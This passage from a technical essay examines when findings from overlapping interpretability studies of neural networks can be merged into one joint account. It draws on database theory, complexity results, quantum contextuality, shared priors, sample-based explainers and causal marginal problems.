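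Atserias and Kolaitis give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a small joint for counted tables on any acyclic schema. It merges the accounts one at a time. At each step it tests every possible row of the merged table and keeps a row only if the counts cannot add up without it. The final joint has no more rows than all the accounts combined, so at most 76 for the chain. A small joint is easier to store, but it can imply strong regularities that no team has observed. In the four-row joint, for example, any two neighbouring features determine all the others.

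For tables on a fixed cyclic schema, researchers can join all the tables and check whether the result projects back onto each one. With m tables of N rows each, the join has at most Nᵐ rows. This is polynomial in N because m is fixed, but it is only practical for small m. With 100 rows per table, the bound is a million rows for three tables and 10²⁰ for ten.

Counts are harder because a joint must assign a whole number of inputs to each row. Irving and Jerrum proved in 1994 that this makes the problem NP-complete for three accounts covering AB, BC and AC. The possible rows form a cube of cells, one for each combination of values of A, B and C. The account of AB gives the total of each line of cells in the C direction, and the other two accounts give the totals in the other two directions. The problem is to decide whether any whole numbers in the cells produce all these totals. Irving and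 Jerrum were studying data security, where a statistical agency publishes some totals from a table and wants to keep the individual entries secret.

Atserias and Kolaitis extended the result to every cyclic schema. To make a loop one variable longer, they add a copy of an existing variable and an account in which the copy always equals the original. The longer loop has a joint exactly when the shorter one does, so testing the longer loop is at least as hard. A similar step handles schemas in which each set omits one variable, and every other cyclic schema contains one of these two patterns.

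With three accounts, fractions may satisfy all the totals when whole numbers cannot, a problem that does not arise with two. De Loera and Onn, in *The Complexity of Three-Way Statistical Tables*, reconstruct an example that Vlach discovered, in which the three variables have three, four and six values and every total is 0 or 1.

The hardness result for counts also requires variables that can take many values. De Loera and Onn show that the three-account problem is NP-complete even if one variable has only three values, provided that the number of values of the other two can grow. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if one variable has only two values, or if all three have a fixed number of values. The result therefore does not apply to three accounts of on/off features, but it could apply to accounts that record which word a model predicts or which position it attends to.

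### A linear program for probabilities

For probabilities, the search for a joint is a linear program, meaning a set of linear equations and inequalities. There is one unknown p(x) for each possible row x of the joint, and every p(x) must be at least 0. For each account i and each of its rows r, there is one equation:

sum of p(x) over all joint rows x that extend r = Pᵢ(r).

Any solution to the program is a joint distribution, and if the program has no solution, no joint distribution exists. Suppose three on/off features are each active half the time, and every two of them differ on 80 percent of inputs. All four combinations occur in each account, so the tables without frequencies merge. With frequencies, the program has eight unknowns and no solution, because at most two of the three pairs can differ on any input. The three rates of difference can therefore add up to at most 200 percent,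 but the accounts require 240. The example also shows that the fast test for pairs of on/off features is not enough once frequencies matter.

Computers can solve a linear program in time polynomial in its size, but here the program has 2ⁿ unknowns for n on/off features. Twenty features give about a million unknowns, which is manageable, but 40 give about 1.1 trillion, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take almost 9 terabytes.

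The number of equations grows much more slowly than the number of possible rows. If teams have studied every pair among 40 features, there are 780 accounts with four rows each, which gives 3,120 equations. A standard theorem about linear programs guarantees that if any joint distribution satisfies these equations, one with at most 3,120 nonzero probabilities does too. But finding it may require searching among about a trillion possible rows.

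The program needs unknowns only for the rows in the join of the tables, since any other row contradicts some account and must have probability 0. The program can therefore be much smaller when the accounts rule out many combinations. On a fixed schema, the join has at most Nᵐ rows, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### Why real collections may still be easy

NP-completeness implies that no polynomial-time method works for every collection of tables unless P = NP, but it doesn't show that any particular collection is hard to merge. It also applies only to merging accounts that researchers already have, and computing an explanation of a network can itself be hard.

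NP-completeness also does not determine how slow the best method must be. Many hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of constraints on n true-or-false variables, where each constraint involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. 3-colouring translates into 3-SAT with three variables for each point, so the tables built from graphs have such an algorithm too.

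This makes no practical difference so far. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store.

Researchers can quickly check whether they face a potentially hard case, because the reduction procedure that recognises acyclic schemas runs in polynomial time, as Atserias and Kolaitis note. Graham discovered this procedure, as did Yu and Ozsoyoglu independently.

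If the schema is cyclic, general-purpose software may still be able to determine whether the accounts merge. For tables, a solver for logical constraints can take a recorded row and search for a full row that extends it and satisfies every account. Each full row it finds also covers one row in every other table, so it may need far fewer searches than there are recorded rows. For probabilities, a solver can start with a few joint rows and add others only when they would help. Both methods can be slow in the worst case.

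The shape of the schema can help even more. Take a loop of 40 on/off features, A₁ to A₄₀, with an account for each pair of neighbours. The full linear program has about 1.1 trillion unknowns. Instead, group the features in threes that all contain A₁:

A₁A₂A₃, A₁A₃A₄, …, A₁A₃₉A₄₀.

These 38 groups form an acyclic schema, and each account in the loop lies inside one of them. As with ABC and ACD on the 4-cycle, it is enough to find a distribution for each group such that the distributions yield the 40 accounts and agree wherever the groups overlap. Each group has eight combinations of values, so the program has only 38 × 8 = 304 unknowns.

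The saving depends on how small the groups can be. A loop of any length needs groups of only three features. But if teams have studied every pair among the 40 features, any acyclic schema that covers all the pairs must have a group that contains all 40. The number of unknowns is then 2⁴⁰ again, unless the accounts rule out most of the combinations. Similarly, De Loera and Onn expect practical methods for statistical tables to exploit particular properties of the data in each application.

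## What the theorems imply for findings from overlapping sets of inputs

The existence and hardness theorems concern accounts of overlapping sets of variables, regardless of where the tables or distributions come from. Interpretability studies also use overlapping sets of inputs, and every value they record comes from the same network. These differences make some collections of findings much easier to merge than the theorems suggest, but give others an additional way to fail to merge. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers proved most of the relevant results for purposes other than studying networks, so applying them to networks is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem.

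### Accounts that give a value for every input

Some accounts state the value of a variable on each input in the region, for example that A is 1 on the input 110 and 0 on 001. If any two such accounts give the same value wherever they cover the same variable and input, we can merge the whole collection. For each variable and input, we copy the value from any account that covers both, since all such accounts agree.

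Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, use the same argument for functions that assign outcomes to measurements, and call it quite trivial. The argument works for any schema and any pattern of overlap between regions. The hardness results don't apply, because comparing lists of values takes polynomial time.

The three teams that studied the three-bit network can merge their findings in this way if they keep a list of inputs. Two teams ran each of the six inputs, and between them they recorded all three features:

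| Input abc | Region 1: A, B | Region 2: B, C | Region 3: A, C | Merged: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | – | 000 |
| 001 | 00 | – | 01 | 001 |
| 011 | – | 11 | 01 | 011 |
| 100 | – | 00 | 10 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 | – | 10 | 110 |
| 111 | 11 | 11 | – | 111 |

The lists merge although the tables do not, because a list also records which input each row came from.

An account can also give its values by a rule, such as "this component copies the second name in the prompt". Rules can be merged in the same way as lists if they agree on every prompt that lies in both regions. For a language model, researchers can usually test only a sample of the shared prompts, so they can estimate how often the rules agree but can't confirm that they always do.

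A list can also record the results of interchange interventions, with each entry describing a pair of inputs (a base and a source) instead of a single input, but merging two such lists leaves gaps. Suppose two teams each study 1,000 inputs, 100 of which they share. The 1,900 distinct inputs form 3.61 million ordered pairs. Each team can test a million pairs, and 10,000 of these are common to both, so together they cover 1.99 million. Neither team's account predicts the results of the other 1.62 million swaps (45 percent), which pair an input that only one team studied with an input that only the other studied.

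### One distribution of inputs

Many studies report only how often values occur together. Suppose that all the teams sample from one distribution D over inputs. The network computes every variable from the input, so we can draw an input x, run the network on it and record all the variables at once. This defines a joint distribution:

P(a₁, …, aₙ) = sum of D(x) over all inputs x on which A₁ = a₁, …, Aₙ = aₙ.

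Summing out some of the variables gives the distribution that a team would measure for the rest. Exact marginals from one distribution are therefore always globally consistent, even on a cyclic schema. Counts are also globally consistent if all the teams run the same batch of inputs, because the joint count for each combination of values is the number of inputs in the batch that produce it. If the network makes random choices, for example when it picks the next word, we include the random numbers in x.

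A joint distribution can be hard to reconstruct from its marginals even when it is known to exist, just as finding a 3-colouring is hard even for a graph known to have one. But researchers with access to the network don't need to reconstruct the distribution, because they can run the network again and record all the variables together.

In physics, a similar argument forms part of Fine's theorem, named after the philosopher Arthur Fine. It concerns experiments in which only certain sets of measurements can be made together. Kunjwal (2014), in *Fine's theorem, noncontextuality, and correlations in Specker's scenario*, states it for any set of measurements and one fixed way of preparing the system. Three conditions are equivalent:

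- A joint distribution over all the measurements yields the observed distribution for every set that experimenters can measure together.
- A hidden state of the system fixes the outcome of each measurement, whichever other measurements accompany it.
- The hidden state fixes only the probability of each outcome, again whichever other measurements accompany it, and the outcomes are independent of one another once we know the state.

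If outcomes are independent given a hidden state, we can get a joint distribution by multiplying their probabilities for each state and then averaging over the states. Conversely, given a joint distribution, we can treat each complete list of outcomes as a hidden state, with the probability that the joint distribution assigns to it. Each of these states fixes all the outcomes, so the outcomes are also independent given the state.

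In a network, the input corresponds to the hidden state, and D to the way the system is prepared. The input fixes the value of every variable, regardless of which other variables a team records, so all the variables have a joint distribution.

Only part of the theorem holds for other kinds of annotated table. *Effect-valued measurement models and contextuality* (2026) points out that independence requires a way to multiply values, which some systems lack. The argument for networks only adds the weights of inputs, so it holds even where values can't be multiplied.

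Quantum systems can produce findings that the argument rules out for networks. Suppose nine features, each with the value +1 or −1, are arranged in a square of three rows and three columns. Six teams each study one row or column. They find that the three values multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the last column. A row and a column share only one feature, so the teams' accounts can agree in pairs. But the product of all nine values would be +1 when calculated from the rows and −1 when calculated from the columns, so no assignment of values to the features fits all six findings. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2023) describes measurements on a pair of quantum particles that produce exactly these results, which a network cannot produce on even one input.

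### What a failed merger reveals

If accounts of a network do not merge, at least one of three things has happened: the teams sampled from different distributions, a variable meant different things in different studies, or an estimate was wrong.

For three on/off features on one distribution, Kunjwal gives the exact limits on how often each pair can differ. On any input where A differs from C, either A differs from B or B differs from C. So the rate at which A and C differ is at most the sum of the other two rates, and the same holds for the other pairs. The three rates also add up to at most 200 percent. If the teams agree on how often each feature is active and the three rates of difference satisfy these four inequalities, a joint distribution over all three features exists. Kunjwal also proves that no collection of accounts can violate two of the inequalities at once.

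The three-region example is far outside these limits, but small violations may be due to chance. If A and B differ 5 percent of the time, and so do B and C, then A and C should differ at most 10 percent of the time. A measured rate of 12 percent is within sampling error of that limit when each team has tested 200 inputs.

A change of meaning can be harder to notice. Dzhafarov and Kon (2018), in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, imagine that Alice records X and Y together, Bob records Y and Z together, and a trusted theory implies that X, Y and Z cannot have a joint distribution. They argue that Alice's Y and Bob's Y must then be different variables, even if both answer the same question and have the same distribution. They therefore label every variable with the context in which it was recorded.

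Dzhafarov (2021), in *Contents, Contexts, and Basics of Contextuality*, describes a survey that asks people whether they want an overseas holiday and whether they worry about catching Covid-19. The answers may depend on which question comes first, so each question gives two variables, one for each order. Dzhafarov looks for a joint distribution in which the two variables for each question agree as often as their individual frequencies allow. If one variable is "yes" for 50 percent of people and the other is "yes" for 60 percent, they must differ at least 10 percent of the time.

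If such a joint distribution exists, the variables depend on context only in the ordinary sense that their frequencies shift. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (2025) warns against confusing these shifts with a true failure to merge, in which no joint distribution exists even after we allow for them.

The three-region example is a true failure by this standard. Each feature has two versions, one from each team that recorded it. The teams' findings form a loop with two equalities and one difference, so in every row of a joint, the two versions must differ for an odd number of the three features. That means at least one feature differs in every row, so the three rates of difference add up to at least 100 percent. Each rate could be zero on its own, because each version of every feature is active half the time.

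The way an interpretability study labels its data can produce a similar failure. Suppose researchers ask a language model which of two concepts fits a text better, and record 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. They do this for A and B, for B and C, and for A and C. The two values differ in every comparison, so the three rates of disagreement add up to 300 percent, and no joint distribution exists even if each concept wins half the time. A's label is a different variable in each of its two comparisons, because a 1 means "fits better than B" in one and "fits better than C" in the other. Similarly, a feature read during a normal run and the same feature read after an intervention on another part of the network are two different variables.

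The people who answered the survey in one order cannot answer it afresh in the other, but a network can process the same input again. Researchers can therefore compute both teams' versions of a feature on the same inputs and check whether they ever differ. In the three-bit network they never do, and the measurements have no noise, so the findings must fail to merge because the teams studied different regions of the input space.

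### A different distribution in each region

The true table for A, B and C over the six inputs that the teams covered is {000, 001, 011, 100, 110, 111}. Its projection onto A and B contains all four combinations, but the first team reported only {00, 11}. The other two projections also contain all four. So a joint account of the network exists, but its projections differ from the regional tables.

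The first team found that A equals B on inputs with a = b, but its table omits that condition. A copies a and B copies b, so A and B must be equal whenever a = b. The finding therefore reflects how the team selected its inputs rather than a link between the two features inside the network.

The findings can be merged if each one states the region of inputs it covers. We can add three columns to the true table that show whether each input lies in regions 1, 2 and 3. Selecting the rows in region 1 and projecting them onto A and B gives {00, 11}, as the first team reported, and we can recover the other two tables in the same way. The findings fail to merge when we read them as statements about all inputs, even though they describe a network that exists.

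Omitting the region can mislead researchers even when a merger succeeds. The first two tables merge into one that describes only the two inputs that regions 1 and 2 share. A researcher who applied it to every input in both regions would wrongly conclude that A always equals C there, when A and C differ on the other four inputs, 001, 110, 011 and 100.

Large overlaps between regions don't prevent this kind of failure. Suppose a network has four features A, B, C and D that copy the bits of its input abcd, and that the teams draw only on these eight inputs:

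0000, 0001, 0011, 0111, 1111, 1110, 1100, 1000.

Four teams study the regions a = b, b = c, c = d and a ≠ d. Each region contains six of the eight inputs, and any two regions share four. Yet the accounts form the same loop as before, with three equalities and one difference, and have no joint. With ten bits there are 20 such inputs, each a block of one digit followed by a block of the other, or a single digit throughout. Each of the ten regions then contains 18 inputs and shares 16 of them with any other region, so the failure can be complete even when any two regions have 89 percent of their inputs in common.

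Hall (2011), in *Relaxed Bell inequalities and Kochen-Specker theorems*, works out how different the distributions must be. Let M be the largest difference between any two of them, measured by adding up |p(x) − q(x)| over all inputs x. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no inputs in common. Now write the four features as +1 and −1, and let ⟨AB⟩ be the average product of A and B. With a single distribution,

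⟨AB⟩ + ⟨BC⟩ + ⟨CD⟩ − ⟨DA⟩ ≤ 2.

Hall's theorem implies that differences between the regional distributions can raise this limit to 2 + 3M, or to 4 once M reaches 2/3. The sum can never exceed 4, so M = 2/3 is enough to reproduce any violation. The four-bit example has M = 2/3 and a sum of 4, so no set of regional distributions with a smaller M could produce that sum. If the four features keep their meaning and the measured sum is 2.3, the regional distributions must differ by at least 0.1, apart from sampling error.

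A claim that states which region of inputs it applies to is less likely to be wrong, but it covers fewer inputs. The three teams' accounts do not cover the inputs 010 and 101, which are in none of their regions. A piecewise causal model, which uses different algorithms on different inputs, specifies the region where each algorithm applies. If each region has its own set of features, researchers also need to translate between the sets. Translating a feature through a loop of regions may not give back the original feature, and *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) treats this failure as one obstacle to a global account.

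### Odds around a loop of regions

Each team reports how common different inputs are within its own region. If we keep the regions, we may still want one distribution over all the inputs that agrees with every report.

Consider three inputs, a, b and c (these letters now stand for whole inputs, not bits). One team samples from {a, b} and draws a twice as often as b. Another samples from {b, c} and draws b twice as often as c. A third samples from {c, a} and draws c twice as often as a. Any two regions share just one input, so the two teams have no relative frequencies to disagree about. But a common distribution P would need

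P(a) = 2P(b), P(b) = 2P(c) and P(c) = 2P(a).

Together these give P(a) = 8P(a), so P(a), P(b) and P(c) are all zero. No such distribution exists, because the odds around the loop would have to multiply to 1 but they multiply to 8.

*Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2025) settles the general question. The paper is about whether people who disagree could have started from the same beliefs and then learned different things. A shared prior is a distribution that gives each person's beliefs when restricted to the possibilities that person has left. In the paper's example, three people try to identify a metal, and each has ruled out some of the possibilities. Their odds, each 3 to 2, multiply to 27/8 around a loop.

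For a network, let Rᵢ be the region of team i and Pᵢ its distribution. A shared prior is a distribution P for which

Pᵢ(x) = P(x) / P(Rᵢ)

for every input x in Rᵢ. Two teams are compatible if they agree on the relative frequencies of the inputs they share. We assume that each team samples every input in its region with positive probability. Biesel and colleagues count two teams as compatible if either gives their overlap probability zero, and this can hide a conflict. If one team draws a and b equally often, while another has the region {b, c} but only ever draws c, they pass the check although they have no shared prior.

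If a prior exists, the ratio Pᵢ(x) / Pⱼ(x) on any shared input equals P(Rⱼ) / P(Rᵢ). The ratios between teams therefore all come from one number for each region. Biesel and colleagues take logarithms and define, for each pair of overlapping regions,

g(i, j) = log(Pᵢ(Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ) / Pⱼ(Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ)).

Pairwise compatible teams have a shared prior exactly when there are numbers f(i), one for each region, such that g(i, j) = f(i) − f(j) for every overlapping pair. If a shared prior P exists, f(i) = −log P(Rᵢ) works. For the converse, we divide each Pᵢ by the exponential of f(i). The rescaled weights agree wherever regions overlap, so they merge in the same way as lists of feature values. Dividing the merged weights by their total gives the shared prior.

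Whether such numbers are sure to exist depends only on how the regions overlap. We can represent the overlaps with a diagram that has a point for each region, a line between any two regions that overlap, and a filled triangle wherever three regions have an input in common. On such an input, the ratio between teams i and j times the ratio between j and k equals the ratio between i and k, so g(i, j) + g(j, k) = g(i, k). This rules out a mismatch around a filled triangle, but one can still arise around an unfilled triangle, such as the loop of a, b and c.

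The first cohomology of the drawing measures whether it has holes of this kind. It vanishes if, whenever numbers assigned to the lines add up correctly around each filled triangle, they are the differences between some numbers assigned to the points. If it vanishes, the theorem guarantees a shared prior for all pairwise compatible teams with this pattern of overlaps. If it does not, some of these teams have no shared prior. Like Vorob'ev's theorem, this one gives an exact condition on the pattern of overlaps, but the overlaps are between sets of inputs instead of sets of variables.

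If some input lies in every region, all the triangles are filled, so compatible teams are guaranteed to have a shared prior. The guarantee can also hold without such an input. Biesel and colleagues give an example with four regions in which every three have a possibility in common but all four do not. The drawing is the surface of a hollow tetrahedron, and the cavity doesn't affect the guarantee because every loop on the surface can be filled.

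A further study can also expose the contradiction around the loop as a direct disagreement between two teams. If a fourth team samples all of {a, b, c}, it cannot agree with all three of the others. Matching the first two would make a four times as common as c, but the third team finds c twice as common as a.

Biesel and colleagues expect the problem to be NP-hard in general, by analogy with the problem of merging marginals. But their theorem provides a fast test when every team lists the probability of each input in its region. The test assigns a number to one region, uses the ratios to work out the numbers for the regions it overlaps, and continues until every connected region has one. It repeats this for any separate group of regions, then checks the remaining overlaps. The problem becomes hard if each team reports only a few variables, because the ordinary problem of merging marginals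 is then the special case in which all the regions are the same.

Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing every dataset from one corpus and using a filter to define each region. The distribution of the corpus is then a shared prior. The three teams that studied the three-bit network have such a prior, because restricting the uniform distribution on the six inputs to each team's region gives that team's distribution. Conflicting odds are more likely when the datasets come from separate sources, each with its own mixture of inputs. Even then, the values of the features on each input merge, so if a team publishes them, others can recompute its frequencies for any distribution on those inputs.

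### When the merged account has to be small

Researchers usually want an explanation shorter than the network, such as a small circuit, a few active features or a single algorithm. The theorems do not guarantee that one exists. Recording all the variables on every input produces a joint distribution, but it may be as complicated as the network itself.

Suppes and Zanotti (1981) found the same limitation with common causes in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* They proved that two-valued variables have a common cause that accounts for all their correlations exactly when they have a joint distribution. The cause they construct has a different value for every combination of the variables' values, so for 20 two-valued features it needs about a million values. They acknowledge that such an artificial cause is of very limited scientific interest.

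A limit on the size of the merged account can prevent a merger even when no regions overlap. Suppose three teams each measure a quantity on a different input, and they find 0 on input 1, 0 on input 2 and 1 on input 3. The three values can be merged into a list. But if the merged account has to be a straight line, any two of the findings fit one, while all three do not. Acyclicity of the schema does not help here, because the conflict comes from the restriction to straight lines.

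Similarly, every pair in a set of variables can have a simple common cause even when the whole set has none. Suppes and Zanotti show that a single normally distributed signal can explain any correlation, short of a perfect one, between two normally distributed variables. If the correlation is 0.49, a signal that has a correlation of 0.7 with each variable is enough, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Now suppose three such variables X, Y and Z have correlations of 0.8 between X and Y, 0.8 between X and Z, and 0.5 between Y and Z. They have a joint distribution, but a single signal that explained all three correlations would need a squared correlation with X of 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1.

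### Measuring a common core of variables

Teams can guarantee that their accounts have a joint if they plan their schema in advance. The simplest plan is for every study to measure the same core of variables K, along with others of its own. If the studies share nothing outside the core, the schema is acyclic, because each new study overlaps with the earlier ones in exactly K. Accounts that agree on the distribution of K then always merge. With S₁, …, Sₘ for the variables that each study adds, one joint is

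P(k, s₁, …, sₘ) = P(k) × P(s₁ | k) × … × P(sₘ | k),

where P(s₁ | k) is the probability of s₁ among inputs on which the core has the value k. Twenty studies with a core of five features and ten further features each would cover 205 features in this way.

A core of variables common to all the studies does not help if the studies also share variables outside it in a loop. For example, adding K to each set in the triangle AB, BC, AC gives KAB, KBC, KAC, which is still cyclic. The teams must also compute the core variables in exactly the same way, so they need to publish the directions or code that define them, not just their names.

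A large core requires many inputs. Twenty on/off features have more than a million possible combinations, so a study of 10,000 inputs covers less than 1 percent of them. Using a small core means relying more on the formula's assumption that the features of different studies are independent once we know the core.

The most serious limit is that the design gives a true joint distribution of the core and any one study's variables only if all the studies sample inputs from the same distribution. In the three-bit network, the first two teams share the core B, agree on its frequency and have an acyclic schema, but their merged account is false on four of the six inputs in their regions.

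If teams must study different regions, they can include the variables that define those regions, such as the language of the text, in the core. Suppose all the regional samples come from one corpus and the core determines whether an input lies in a given region. Then P(s₁ | k) is the same in the region as in the whole corpus for every value of k that occurs in the region. Researchers can combine these conditional findings with the corpus's distribution of K. For values of k that a study never sampled, the distribution of its variables remains unknown.

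If every team can run the network, it is simpler to choose one set of inputs, record all the variables on it and publish the values for each input. The teams can then merge their lists whatever the schema. A common core is more useful when some variables are too expensive to measure on every input, as human judgements often are, or when teams publish only summaries.

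## Proofs about merging explanations and causal models

Interpretability findings are often stated as rules, such as "whenever this feature is active, the model answers yes". These rules also apply to untested inputs, where two rules can contradict each other even if both are right about every tested input. Proofs about explanations of classifiers and about causal models deal with such rules.

### Explanations drawn from a sample

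Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study programs that sort inputs into classes. An explanation is a list of feature values that is enough to settle the class, such as "gives milk" for "mammal". (A feature here is a property of the input, not a direction in a network's activations.) An explainer is a method that takes a sample of inputs with their classes and returns explanations for each input in the sample. Four of the requirements they consider are:

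- **Feasibility:** an explanation mentions only values that the input has.
- **Success:** every input in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- **Coherence:** if two inputs have different classes, their explanations contradict each other on some feature, so no input can satisfy both.
- **Irreducibility:** an explanation contains no spare values. If we delete any one of them, what remains also fits some input in the sample with a different class.

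No explainer can meet all four requirements on every sample. The proof needs only three inputs with two features:

| f₁ | f₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

An explanation cannot fit a sampled input of another class, because that input would then satisfy explanations for two different classes, which would violate coherence. For the input 01, this excludes "f₁ = 0", because 00 has the same value and belongs to class 2. The list "f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1" fits only 01, but f₁ = 0 is unnecessary because f₂ = 1 already singles out this input. So "f₂ = 1" is the only explanation for class 0. By the same reasoning, "f₁ = 1" is the only explanation for class 1.

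The input 11 is not in the sample, and it satisfies both explanations. It can have only one class, so at least one explanation is wrong about it. Irreducibility caused this conflict by removing the values that would have prevented any input from satisfying both.

The same thing happens with real data. Amgoud and colleagues use a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. The shortest explanation for the antelope's class is that it gives milk, and the shortest for the crow's is that it has feathers. These explanations would assign different classes to an animal with both features, though the dataset contains no such animal.

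Explanations checked against every possible input cannot clash in this way. If two explanations for different classes were compatible, some input would satisfy both and need two classes, so at least one explanation would have failed the check. But checking an explanation against all inputs is co-NP-complete, so finding a counterexample is as hard as any problem in NP. Checking it against a sample of m inputs with n features takes about m × n steps.

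Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, find the same trade-off when some combinations of values are impossible. Such constraints can make a clash harmless, for example if input 11 cannot occur. They can also produce misleading explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only f₁, and the combination f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0 never occurs. Then f₂ = 0 guarantees f₁ = 0, so "f₂ = 0" counts as an explanation although the classifier does not use f₂. Cooper and Amgoud discard it because "f₁ = 0" applies to every input it covers and to others.

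### Coherent explainers

A method can satisfy feasibility, success and coherence together if its explanations may include unnecessary values. Amgoud and colleagues call methods that satisfy all three coherent explainers. The simplest gives the whole input as the explanation, which is useless. A more informative one, the irrefutable explainer, keeps every explanation that fits the sample and doesn't conflict with any other explanation that fits it. Another option is to fit a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, to the sample and explain the tree's behaviour on all possible inputs.

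For the three-input sample, the shortest explanations are:

| Method | Input 01 | Input 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible, not coherent | f₂ = 1 | f₁ = 1 |
| Irrefutable | f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1 | f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0 |
| Tree that tests f₂ first | f₂ = 1 | f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0 |
| Tree that tests f₁ first | f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1 | f₁ = 1 |

Irrefutable explanations can be long. In the zoo dataset, the one for the antelope lists 14 of the 16 features. A decision tree gives shorter explanations, such as "gives milk" for the antelope and "has feathers and gives no milk" for the crow. However, the tree assigns classes to unseen inputs arbitrarily, and the original classifier may classify them differently. In the small example, the two trees put 11 in different classes. Coherence therefore guarantees that the explanations agree with one another, but not that they are true outside the sample.

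Coherence only requires explanations to agree in pairs, and here that is enough to merge them. Amgoud and colleagues prove that if a coherent set of explanations fits the sample and covers every input in it, there is a single classifier that makes every explanation in the set true on all inputs. As with lists of feature values, we build the classifier by giving each input the class from any explanation it satisfies. Inputs that satisfy none can have any class.

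Two explanations are enough to reveal a contradiction, because a contradiction would need an input with two classes. The trouble with these explanations therefore does not come from a cycle, as it did with the tables. The NP-completeness of merging tables does not apply either, because we only have to look through each pair of explanations for a feature on which they differ. The danger is that researchers will compare rules only on inputs they have already recorded. They should instead compare the conditions in the rules, then look for an input that meets both and run the network on it. For a language model, such an input may be hard to write or may not exist.

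### Causal assumptions that determine a joint

Even on an acyclic schema, many joint distributions usually fit the accounts. Causal knowledge can sometimes determine which one is correct. *Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* (Janzing, 2018) shows this with distributions for X and Y and for Y and Z. Suppose that X causes Y, that Y causes Z, and that neither pair has a common cause. Then X cannot also affect Z directly, because it would be a common cause of Y and Z. Nor can anything else cause both X and Z, because it would affect Y through X and so be a common cause of Y and Z. This leaves only the chain X → Y → Z, so X and Z are independent given Y, and the merging formula gives the true joint. In the earlier example where A agrees with B, and B with C, on 90 percent of inputs, such a chain would fix the agreement between A and C at 82 percent.

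The assumption is strong for a network, since features that respond to the same part of the input have a common cause. Experiments on single pairs may also miss a direct link from X to Z, because in special cases the link does not show up in the relation between Y and Z. Janzing assumes that such coincidences do not occur. He also proposes a modest standard, that causal models should correctly predict the statistics of variables nobody has yet measured together. To test the chain, one would measure A and C on the same inputs and see whether they agree 82 percent of the time.

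Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, point out a more general case. Suppose we know which variables directly cause which, the causal links contain no cycle, and there are no hidden common causes. The joint distribution is then the product of the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. So if every variable appears in some study together with all its direct causes, the studies provide the same information as measuring all the variables at once.

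Causal claims can also be compatible in pairs but not all together. Suppose three teams report that A causes B, that B causes C, and that C causes A. Any two of these claims form a chain, but all three form a cycle, which Janzing's and Gresele's models exclude. Variables at fixed positions in a network that passes information only forward cannot form a cycle either, so teams that reported one there would have to mean different things by at least one of the letters.

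Research on combining human experts' opinions meets the same difficulty. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) gives a way to merge two compatible causal models and proves that statements about one model's variables keep their truth value in the merged model. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) takes the description of each variable from the model that explains it best. It proves that three models can be merged in either order. The proof assumes that the models are pairwise compatible, and also that the first is compatible with the merger of the second and third, and the third with the merger of the first and second.

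### A merger of counterfactual claims

A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in the same case if one variable had been different. Gresele and colleagues ask when causal models of overlapping sets of variables can be combined into one joint model that agrees with all the counterfactual claims of the original models. They call this the causal marginal problem.

Suppose two independent on/off features X and Y both influence an on/off output Z. One team has studied X with Z, and another has studied Y with Z. On a given input, Z can respond to X in four ways: it can be 0 for both values of X, be 1 for both, copy X, or be the opposite of X. A causal model of X and Z gives the share of inputs on which each response occurs.

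The first team finds that Z is 1 on half of the inputs, whether X is set to 0 or 1. The shares must then be λ, λ, ½ − λ and ½ − λ, for some λ between 0 and ½. X never affects Z if λ is ½, and changing X always flips Z if λ is 0. This experiment cannot distinguish these models, because all of them make Z equal 1 on half of the inputs.

The second team finds that Y is 1 on 60 percent of inputs, and that Z is never 1 when Y is 0. So on the 40 percent of inputs where Y is 0, Z is 0 for both values of X. The first share must therefore be at least 40 percent, which narrows all four:

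| Response of Z to X | First account alone | Both accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0–50% | 40–50% |
| Always 1 | 0–50% | 40–50% |
| Copies X | 0–50% | 0–10% |
| Opposite of X | 0–50% | 0–10% |

Changing X can now flip Z on at most 20 percent of inputs, whereas under the first account alone it could flip Z on up to 100 percent. Neither team measured X and Y together. In general, if Y is 1 on a share θ of inputs, λ must be at least 1 − θ. When θ is one half, Z always equals Y and X has no influence.

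Merging does not always help this much. In simulations with random distributions, Gresele and colleagues found that adding the second account narrowed the possibilities in at least 30 percent of cases, sometimes by more than half. They also prove that, with two independent causes and on/off variables, merging can rule out models in which a cause has a strong influence, but never the model in which the cause has the weakest influence allowed by its own account. Two models can also be incompatible even though each could be merged with a different version of the other.

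The computation required grows quickly with the size of the merger. With m on/off causes, Z can respond in 2^(2ᵐ) ways, which is 16 for two causes, 65,536 for four and about 4.3 billion for five.

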